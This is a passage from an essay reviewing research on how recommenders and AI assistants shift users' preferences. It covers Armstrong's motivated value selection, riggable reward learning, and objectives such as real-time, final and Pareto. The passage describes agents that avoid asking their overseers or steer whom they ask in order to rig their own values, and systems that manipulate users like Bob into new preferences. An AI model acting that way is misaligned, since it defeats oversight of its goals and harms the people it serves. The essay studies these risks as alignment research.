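She chose A in both cases, but the service learned very little from the second because nearly everyone chooses A when it is promoted. After three such choices, a service that didn't account for its own promotion would put the probability that she prefers A at 99%, when it should be 63%. If she looks for B despite the promotion, that is much stronger evidence, and the probability that she prefers B is 80%.

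To make this correction, a service must know how much its promotion changes people's choices. It can find out by promoting A to some randomly chosen users and not to others. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes a way to check the result by giving 25 items nearly twice as much exposure and testing whether the model still infers the same preferences.

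Real services often fail to make the correction even when they have the data. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, blame common engineering practices, such as dividing a system into modules. For example, one module might learn from what people play without any record of what another module promoted. Experiments can add to the problem. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a field experiment with celebrity content in which the intervention generated new signals, and the platform used these to update its estimates of users' interests. According to the paper, the effects should be largest among users who had already seen a moderate amount of such content, because the platform had some evidence of their interest but it was inconclusive.

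### When promotion changed the preference

The calculation assumes that the promotion masked the listener's preference without changing it. The service could test this by no longer promoting A. Suppose she preferred B in January, and the service promoted A for six months and then displayed both albums equally again. If she goes back to B, the promotion only masked her preference. If she chooses A three times in a row, the service can be about 99% sure, starting again from even odds, that she now prefers A.

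That makes it easy to predict what she will play on Sunday, but it is not evidence of whether her preference should count. The probability would be the same if a friend had lent her the album, or if the service had promoted it only because it pays lower royalties on A. With more data of this kind, the service can estimate what she wants with more confidence, but it still can't determine whether that preference should count.

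She could also be mistaken about her own taste. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes but has to discover them through experiences that a company arranges. Suppose the listener would get 5 units of enjoyment from each album but believes she would get 7 from A and 3 from B. If the service always plays them together, she expects 10 units and gets 10, so nothing corrects her. Hearing either album alone would show her the mistake. Even a company that doesn't know her mistakes can slow her learning by repeating popular combinations, or speed it up with combinations that break the usual pattern. Asking her which album she prefers wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would honestly say A.

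This model assumes the listener has a settled taste to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people construct many of their preferences as they go along, including while answering questions about them. For example, people are more likely to favor a medical treatment when doctors describe its results as survival rates instead of death rates, although the odds are identical. If preferences form this way, a service that asks the listener what she likes may partly create her answer.

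People's answers also change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as time went on, while others seemed to answer partly at random. An AI system should presumably follow a considered change of mind and ignore one caused by tiredness, but choices alone don't show which has occurred. So if the listener switches from B to A, the service can't be sure that it caused the change.

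### A learner that can choose its evidence

The service in these examples distorts its evidence by accident, but a system that plans ahead may have a reason to do so deliberately. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls it "motivated value selection" when an agent's current values lead it to manipulate how it acquires new ones.

His example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. A machine gives equal probability to two theories of what it should value, cake and death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask its programmer for guidance first. It has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give death a 50% chance of being right, so it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The machine doesn't ask, because not asking gives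 it the higher score.

The machine can predict the answer without adopting it, but Armstrong proposes a rule called "conservation of expected ethics" to prevent this. Whatever the machine does, the probability it expects to give each theory later must equal the probability it gives that theory now, and this must hold given any fact it might learn. If it knows the programmer will say "cake", it must already value cake, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. It can still ask questions when it doesn't know the answers. Armstrong admits it isn't clear how to build such a machine.

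Without a rule like this, an advanced system could skew the answers in its favor by choosing whom to ask, using leading questions, or waiting until people are tired. For instance, a companion app could ask its user at one in the morning, instead of after breakfast, whether she wants longer conversations.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give precise names to the ways a learner can affect what it learns. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

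A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if what the learner ends up valuing depends only on facts it can't affect. This is true of the child if the parents agree with each other, since asking either of them just reveals what both think.

A process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change, on average, which values it ends up with. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This can lead to absurd behavior. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point for asking the father. Yet asking her lowers the score by either standard, from 10 to 9 if banker is the right career and from 1 to 0 if doctor is.

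Some processes are unriggable but still influenceable. Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent, and each parent independently has a 50% chance of answering "banker". Choosing which parent to ask doesn't change the odds of hearing that answer, but it does determine the career when the parents disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple programs to act out the story on a small grid. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned to go straight to the banker's money without asking either of them. This earned 4.9 points by the program's own scoring, but −0.1 when scored as a doctor.

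This matters for proposals to make recommenders serve people's preferences instead of maximizing clicks. A music service whose goal is to give the listener whatever she will say she wants in December can do well by making her want something easy to supply, so the pop campaign could be the best strategy for this goal too.

One remedy is to give the learner a target it cannot influence. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to instructing a machine to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine can put its own message in the envelope, but this won't change what the person would have written. In the grid tests, programs that worked this way did not manipulate their learning. They scored well, but only because the researchers had decided that the mother's answer was correct and had built these programs to follow it. The tests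 therefore show that such a program won't evade the standard its designers give it, but not whether that standard is good.

For the listener, the equivalent standard would be what she would have wanted in December if the service had never existed. The service would then have no incentive to change her taste, but it might keep playing her guitar bands even though she now loves ambient music. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so designers who want to rule out rigging would have to get a great deal right in advance.

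### Staying close to "safe" changes

A less rigid approach is to let preferences change but penalize changes that look suspicious. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies do this before releasing a new recommender.

The researchers first train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose. From each user's history, the model estimates her current preferences and predicts her next choice. The researchers can then simulate a new recommender by letting it pick a list of items, having the model predict the user's choice, adding that choice to her history, and repeating. This gives an estimate of how her preferences would develop under a system that nobody has used yet.

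They then compare this path with "safe shifts", changes they consider reasonably safe. One is no change from her initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They measure how much she would have liked the items she chose if her preferences had followed a safe path. A recommender that made her love something she would otherwise have hated does badly on this measure.

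They tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences could drift toward whatever was easiest to satisfy. The table shows how well each recommender's items matched three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
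| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender pleased users most at the time, but partly by changing their tastes. By their original preferences, its choices were worthless. The version with the penalty scored far better on both safe measures, as expected, since the researchers trained it to maximize the total. The more informative result is that its engagement was about 30% lower than the ordinary version's. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on the model's predictions instead of on the simulated users themselves. Before release, a company could train only on such predictions.

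The evidence is still limited. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting people's preferences, and they assumed that they roughly knew how preferences lead to choices. They also acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the method will penalize some harmless changes. It might penalize the listener's love of ambient music, for example, because she would probably never have heard enough of it to love it if a recommender had played her songs at random from a huge catalog.

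The method doesn't use meta-preferences, which is an advantage if the system may have shaped them. A recommender can't avoid the penalty by getting the listener to approve of her new taste. But her initial preferences are only those she had when the measurement began, so if she had already used the feed for ten years, the method would protect tastes and standards that the feed had helped to form.

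### Asking which changes are welcome

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that comparing a change with a baseline can't show whether the person welcomes it. If two listeners moved equally far from guitar music, a penalty based on that comparison would treat them alike, even if one was delighted and the other wished she could get her old enthusiasm back.

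One author, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because so many dishes contain them. A recommender that kept this author's tastes stable would serve that author poorly. Someone might also be happy to come to like jazz by hearing good recordings, but object to a feed that played jazz whenever she was too tired to skip it.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing people something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. Like Brown, they also suggest showing users the preferences it has inferred, so that users can disagree. If it infers from a few evenings' viewing that a man loves 1970s musicals, he can explain that his visiting mother was the one watching them.

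A system would have to ask people what they want to want because, as Brown argued about clicks and viewing time, their behavior reveals little about it. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that working out both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behavior requires normative assumptions, such as that staying up until two to watch videos is a lapse.

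An AI system can influence people's answers to questions about meta-preferences, just as it can influence their choices between albums. Suppose 90% of people who would welcome a change on reflection say they welcome it, and so do 20% of those who would not. If the two groups are the same size, a yes raises the probability that someone would welcome the change on reflection from 0.5 to 0.82. If an app has spent months telling people how much they have grown, the rates might be 95% and 80%, and a yes would raise the probability only to 0.54. If the app has changed the standards people use when they reflect, as it may have done with the companion user, even a perfectly reliable yes shows only what they now approve of.

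Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could try to change people's meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. They think meta-preferences are fairly stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change that wish. This is some reassurance about a feed that someone looks at for ten minutes a day, but less about a companion she confides in every night for years, which has more chance than a restaurant to affect how she sees herself.

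### Reasoning with the user

A single yes-or-no question gives a person little chance to examine her answer. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a longer conversation. Lang imagines a personalized AI advisor that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and gives advice that would bring the two closer together. When her hopes seem to change, an advisor that holds her to the old ones may ignore real growth, but one that accepts every revision may help her make excuses.

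Suppose an advisor of this kind has a record of the companion user's plan to rejoin her choir. In October it reminds her, and she says that singing doesn't matter to her. The advisor's model of her preferences may have been wrong all along. She may have changed her mind. Or she may still want to sing, but find it easier to deny this than to leave the house. Lang suggests that if she is honest and knows herself well, "I never cared about it" usually points to a mistaken model and "I no longer care about it" to a real change. It is harder to tell which explanation is right if she is not honest or does not know herself well.

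Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user each give reasons and question the other's. The advisor might ask the user what changed, how she felt when it reminded her, and whether she has ever been glad she went out when she didn't feel like it. She has to explain why the advisor should believe her aims have changed, but she doesn't have to prove that giving up singing is a good idea. A sudden, major change with no obvious cause needs more explanation than a small one with a clear motive. If the conversation settles nothing, the advisor should leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence.

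This uses her own knowledge better than a penalty does, and it could reveal a conflict that doesn't show in her nightly choices. But the advisor may also have shaped the aims it is asking about. Lang discusses this danger and notes that people often give machines too much authority. If the advisor tells her that she has outgrown the choir, she may believe it and stop singing, which would make the claim true. Lang thinks the risk is greatest for isolated or impressionable people who consult an advisor constantly, and recommends that advisors stick to factual, minimally biasing answers unless users choose otherwise.

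Lang replies with a version of the parity argument, that none of this is new. But a friend who talks someone out of choir doesn't usually also keep the official record of what she wants and decide when to revise it. The rule about explanations is also weak against gradual change. An app that gradually changed her aims would do so in many small steps, each with a plausible motive, and those are the changes that need the least explanation. Comparing her aims with what she wrote before she had the app would catch more of them than comparing this month with last month, but someone who has used such an app since she was twelve may have no earlier record.

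She might also want to personalize the advisor's rules for accepting changes, but Lang argues that this would be self-defeating. If she persuades the advisor to adopt a new theory of how values change, and it accepts the theory by its old rules, it gives up the rules that justified accepting it. Designers therefore have to settle at least some of these rules before she uses the advisor, and they can't learn which rules to choose by watching what she does.

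## Which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve

Even if a system had complete information about a person's past, present and possible future preferences, its designers would still have to decide which ones it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Her earlier and current preferences are both clear, but this doesn't settle which the assistant should follow.

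The case is harder if the assistant helped change Alice's mind. Suppose it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes them, and she ends up eating what she likes, free of guilt and truly content, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

### A model in which preferences can change

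Researchers who train systems by trial and error usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a set of reward functions, one for each frame of mind the person might be in. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

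M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she judges what happens, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′ if the world starts in s, the person starts in θ, and the system takes action a. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give the move from s to s′ under action a if she were in cognitive state θ.

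In this model, the system's actions can change both the person and the world. Each version of the person has a view about every step, including steps that happen while she is in a different frame of mind. For example, on the day of her first request, Alice already had a view about what the assistant should do if she later asked for fast food.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If one policy is best by the scores of every version of the person, the system should presumably follow it. When there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". The model then can't be used to choose a policy until somebody decides which versions' scores count.

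### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. The table shows how each version of Bob scores each action. The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to this one.

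| | Bob's original preferences | Bob's altered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

A system that serves Bob's original preferences should never show him these theories, even if he comes to love them, while one that serves his altered preferences should always show them, even if he has recovered.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives each theory when he sees it. He gives the first theory −100 because he still has his original preferences. By the time he sees the second, his preferences have changed, and he gives it 100.

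| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead will leave Bob alone, and one that plans three or more will convert him. A stronger objection from the original Bob would only raise the number of steps needed. If he gave the first theory −10,000, a system that planned at least 113 steps ahead would still convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two versions and can't return to the first after changing. If the altered version's average score can exceed anything the system could achieve without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

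The original Bob could try to protect himself by exaggerating, giving a score that grows as the system plans further ahead. But the altered Bob could then exaggerate too, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose scores count. In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that version θ of a person gives to step t. The person starts as θ₀, is θₜ at step t, and ends as θ_H. Σ means the sum over all steps, and where chance is involved, the system uses the average result.

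| Objective | What the system aims for | What it does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Highest Σ R(θₜ, t), judging each step by his preferences at the time | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final | Highest Σ R(θ_H, t), judging every step by his preferences at the end | Converts him |
| Initial | Highest Σ R(θ₀, t), judging every step by his preferences at the start | Leaves him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
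| Natural-shift | Highest Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) × R(θ, t) | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained | Highest Σ R(θₜ, t) among policies under which his preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Highest R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
| Privileged | Highest Σ R(θ⋆, t), where designers choose the version θ⋆ | Depends on the version they choose |
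| Pareto | Σ R(θ, t) at least as high as for doing nothing, for every θ, with no further gain possible for one θ except at another's expense | Leaves him alone |

The real-time objective resembles training a recommender to maximize clicks over a long period. The final objective is closer to training a chatbot on people's ratings, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The final objective allows even more manipulation. Under it, a system that plans only one step ahead will still convert Bob, because he judges that step after it has changed him.

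Judging everything by a person's initial preferences removes the system's incentive to change the standard, but it can also trap the person in those preferences, a problem Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Updating the system's record of his preferences may not help, because someone kept in one frame of mind will probably ask to stay there. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

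A system that serves someone's initial preferences can also drive him away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores each step of that life −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences keeps encouraging him anyway, because his earlier self would have approved.

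The natural-shift objective was meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system. It does no better here, because the reluctant poet would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant serves that ambition. Under the final objective, the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back with approval. The real-time objective, which fails badly with Bob, gets this case right because the poet's unhappiness counts while he is unhappy.

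A myopic system leaves the original Bob alone, but it makes the poet miserable and favors clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately. Planning further ahead can remove the incentive to use clickbait, because readers who feel cheated eventually trust the service less. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But planning further ahead can also give a system an incentive to make people addicted.

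The constrained objective rules out all influence, which leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples. It would also prevent a tutor from giving a pupil a love of history.

The Pareto rule allows some influence. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than his target, so he drinks one. By making him more anxious about dehydration, the system can raise his target to three, and he then drinks two. The rule permits this because every version of Charlie, including the more anxious one, prefers it to the system doing nothing. The real-time objective forbids it because of the anxiety. Carroll and colleagues consider doing nothing roughly acceptable here, but find it hard to say whether raising Charlie's target is acceptable.

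But the versions of a person often disagree, and when every other policy is worse than inaction for at least one of them, the rule requires the system to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen in many real situations. The rule also gives a veto to every version of the person that the system could bring about. A system able to talk Bob into any of a hundred ideologies would have to satisfy all hundred resulting Bobs. This makes the rule strictest for the most persuasive systems, which may be sensible, but it also lets a version of Bob who will never exist block something the actual Bob wants.

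The remaining option is the privileged objective, under which designers choose the version of the person whose judgment counts. They might choose Bob as he would be if he were calm and fully informed. But they can't consult that Bob, so they would have to guess what he would think. And even a well-chosen version can have an ambition like the poet's.

### The same numbers with a different story

The scores for doing nothing in Bob's table come from an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges and scores them −100. After exercising, she feels energized and wants the trainer to nudge her, even on future days when she is tired and won't want it to.

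Diana's case has the same numbers and probabilities as Bob's, with "nudge" in place of "show conspiracy theories". Yet many people who would side with the original Bob would side with the energized Diana, whose preferences exist only because of the trainer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not be enough to identify the right behavior. Suppose a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Any objective that depends only on the scores and probabilities will treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

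Someone could object that this shows only that the model leaves out too much. Bob and Diana might have had different scores if the scores had captured everything they care about. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on missing information, but they doubt that anyone could collect all of it and express it as scores. Their doubt seems right. Diana may also have good reason to resent a machine that pesters her when she is tired, and her scores don't show whether her tiredness comes from laziness or illness.

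The facts that explain our different verdicts are also fairly ordinary. Bob's new preferences rest on false claims, and he might well give them up if he learned the truth. Diana's rest on how she feels after exercise, which she can judge for herself. A score leaves out these differences in reasons and history.

### Satisfying people by changing what they want

Bob's case also raises a doubt about satisfaction itself. A defender of the real-time objective could argue that the system has benefited Bob, because the altered Bob is more satisfied than the original Bob ever was.

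Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which this defense looks much worse. Inaction scores 5 per step and influence scores 0 under the person's original preferences, while under the altered preferences they score 25 and 20. Both versions of the person would rather the system did nothing. Doing nothing for ten steps scores 50 in total. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last scores 0 for the first step, 20 for each of the next eight and 25 for the tenth, for a total of 185. Under the real-time objective, the system therefore keeps doing something that neither version wants, because the altered version gives everything higher scores.

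A score of 20 from one version of a person may not mean more satisfaction than a score of 5 from another, just as higher marks from a generous teacher don't necessarily mean better pupils than lower marks from a strict one. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it makes sense at all to compare satisfaction between a person's earlier and later selves.

Satisfying more or stronger desires need not make a life better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have plenty. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, and the dose gives no pleasure. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the addiction improves your life, because you satisfy a strong desire every day. But most people would refuse the offer. Christoph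 Fehige later went further, arguing that creating a desire and then satisfying it does a person no good. On his view, what matters is avoiding frustrated desires.

Fehige's conclusion is hard to accept in the listener's case, because her evenings seem better since her feed gave her a desire for ambient music and then satisfied it. But she also enjoys the music, while Parfit's addict gets nothing from the drug except relief from wanting it. So we can agree that she gained something without thinking that satisfying a desire is a gain in itself.

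Fehige's view also too readily counts removing a desire as helping someone. The simulated chatbot that talked travelers out of their trips left them with no frustrated wish to go, and a companion app could likewise leave a lonely woman with no frustrated wish for friends by making her stop wanting them. Losing a desire is sometimes a relief, as it may be for an injured climber who no longer longs for the mountains. But the climber cannot have what he wanted, whereas the travelers could have gone to New York if the software had worked. When a system could either give people what they want or change what they want, a rise in satisfaction is poor evidence that it made the better choice.

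### Compared with what?

The natural-shift, constrained and Pareto objectives all depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing. Many systems can't do nothing; a feed, for example, has to put some post at the top. In the paper's clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because they expect a site that ranks posts by users' votes to show it by default. They admit this is somewhat arbitrary, and advise more caution about influence wherever inaction is especially hard to define.

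The difficulty grows as more of life involves AI. We could measure one chatbot's influence on the voter's opinion by asking what he would think if that chatbot alone had not existed. But he would probably have asked another chatbot, which might have learned from much the same text. Suppose a city has five popular chatbots, and together they move support for the road charge by 10 percentage points. If any one disappeared, its users would switch to the others, and the shift would still be 9.5 points. Each company could truthfully say that its product made a difference of half a point. These differences add up to 2.5 points, so no company would take responsibility for the other 7.5.

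We could instead ask what people would want if there were no AI at all. That comparison captures the whole 10 points, but nobody can observe the city without AI. Surveys from before chatbots don't describe it either, since opinions about traffic would have changed anyway. For a girl who has talked to AI systems since she learned to read, the question of what she would have wanted without them may have no definite answer, much like the question of what she would have wanted if she had grown up in another century.

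A more practical comparison is with another system that the company could have released. Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions and see how their preferences diverge, as Kirk and colleagues did with warm and cold chatbots. Kanwal and Tran also let the comparison depend on the setting, and suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor. These comparisons can show which changes come from a company's design choices, though not what people would have preferred without any influence from AI. But if every version pushes people the same way, comparing them won't reveal that influence. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring one version that works very differently, such as a feed sorted by date.

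This kind of comparison cannot show that a difference is bad. Kanwal and Tran point out that a person's existing course may involve addiction or the effects of discrimination, and that a system might need to intervene to protect her ability to run her own life. For example, the preferences a gambler would develop if every system left him alone might ruin him.

### Influence budgets

If a system can't avoid influencing people, its designers could limit how much it does so. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget. At each time t, the designers estimate the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, and measure the distance between them, Δ(t). The system must keep within two limits:

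Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is the total budget and δ is the cap at each moment. The proposal leaves open how to measure the distance, which baseline to use and how large B and δ should be.

The choice of numbers matters less than what the formula counts. Suppose we measure a preference weekly as the probability that someone would choose one option over another, with a budget of 5 and a cap of 0.4. A feed that makes a listener 0.1 more likely to choose ambient music uses 0.1 of the budget every week that the difference lasts. After a year the total is 5.2, which exceeds the budget. A feed that makes a voter 0.4 more likely to choose a candidate during the four weeks before an election uses only 1.6, and passes. The budget is therefore stricter on a mild, lasting change in taste than on a large shift timed to decide a vote.

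Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change. But as written, it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any one time, so a system could shift them by the full 0.4 in a day. The formula also compares expected preferences, which can hide large changes. If a system is equally likely to move someone sharply left or right, her expected position may not change. Designers could fix both problems by limiting the change from one week to the next and by measuring the average size of the shifts, regardless of direction.

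A budget that limits how much a person's preferences may change doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Learning to love Portuguese novels and learning to love slot machines could use up the same amount of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest four further constraints. A system should avoid setting someone's immediate wants against her deeper commitments. She should not regret how things went when she looks back at the end of the period. The factual errors behind her preferences should not grow. And when the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

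The constraint about looking back uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so it has the same weakness as the final objective, and the altered Bob would pass it. The constraint on factual errors works better. It counts against converting Bob, whose new preferences depend on false beliefs, but not against nudging Diana, whereas the eight objectives don't distinguish the two cases. A budget can't be the main test of whether an influence is acceptable, but it is still useful as a second safeguard, since designers will fail to foresee some kinds of bad influence and a limit on the total can contain the damage from those too.

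### Norms that fit the role

People usually judge someone's influence on others by that person's role. For example, we expect teachers to change what their pupils care about, but we would object if a waiter tried to change what we care about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI, arguing that systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

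This approach handles Bob and Diana well. A personal trainer's job is to encourage reluctant people to exercise, so Diana's trainer may nudge her, within the limits human trainers already observe. Changing Bob's view of the world is not a video service's job. The approach also explains why booking software should not talk a traveler out of her trip, although a friend who knew she couldn't afford it might. We can judge each case without adding up the scores that a person's different selves would give.

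It works less well where the role is new. A companion AI is a little like a friend, a pet, a diary and a paid entertainer, and people expect different things of each. A friend can say he will miss someone, but a paid entertainer who said so every night to keep a customer in his bar would be taking advantage. A general chatbot makes this harder by changing roles within a conversation. It may explain the road charge as a teacher would, then help the voter write a letter in favor of it as a secretary would. By then he may not remember which of his opinions he held before the conversation.

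Existing roles can also have bad norms. For much of the twentieth century, many people thought that part of a doctor's job was to keep a fatal diagnosis from the patient. People can revise such norms by negotiating, but AI may have partly shaped the negotiators' own preferences. If most users have grown used to AI companions that plead with them to stay, they may agree to a standard that allows this pleading. Negotiation is still useful, since people who disagree can point out what the others have stopped noticing, but the agreement is stronger evidence if it includes people who don't use the product.

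### Richer models of value

Another response is to give systems a better description of what people care about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that rankings and scores are too thin for this purpose. It proposes "thick" models of value, which would give values and norms more structure and let a system tell a person's lasting values from her passing preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe the proposal as covering organizations and institutions as well as the technology, and as including norms, roles and obligations.

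Such a model might record why the reluctant poet wanted to write. If he hoped to say something true about his childhood, the assistant could suggest that he try an essay or write a few evenings a week. If he only wanted people to admire him, the assistant could help him see that. Either response would serve him better than choosing between his wish to be a poet and his hatred of being one, which is all the assistant can do with the scores.

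It might even help with the altered Bob. He probably still values finding out what is really going on, and may believe that the conspiracy theories help him do it. If so, they serve that value badly, and a system could offer him better evidence for the sake of something he cares about now, without having to side with his earlier self against his present one.

This depends on some of Bob's values surviving the change. If the system had also persuaded him that loyalty to his new friends matters more than the truth, an accurate model would record that too. A model rich enough to interpret people also leaves more room to misinterpret them. The assistant might decide that a man's real value is health when he just wants a cigarette, and treat his request as a passing preference. Alice's fast food raises the same worry, although she at least told the assistant in advance which of her wishes to take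 more seriously.

Kanwal and Tran object that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what coherent values would look like without giving a mechanism for training or controlling a system to respect them, which is a fair criticism of it as engineering. But the eight objectives are precise enough to program, and the case of Bob and Diana suggests that more precision of that kind won't tell designers whom to side with. To decide that, they need information a thick model is meant to hold, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true and what Diana hired her trainer to do.
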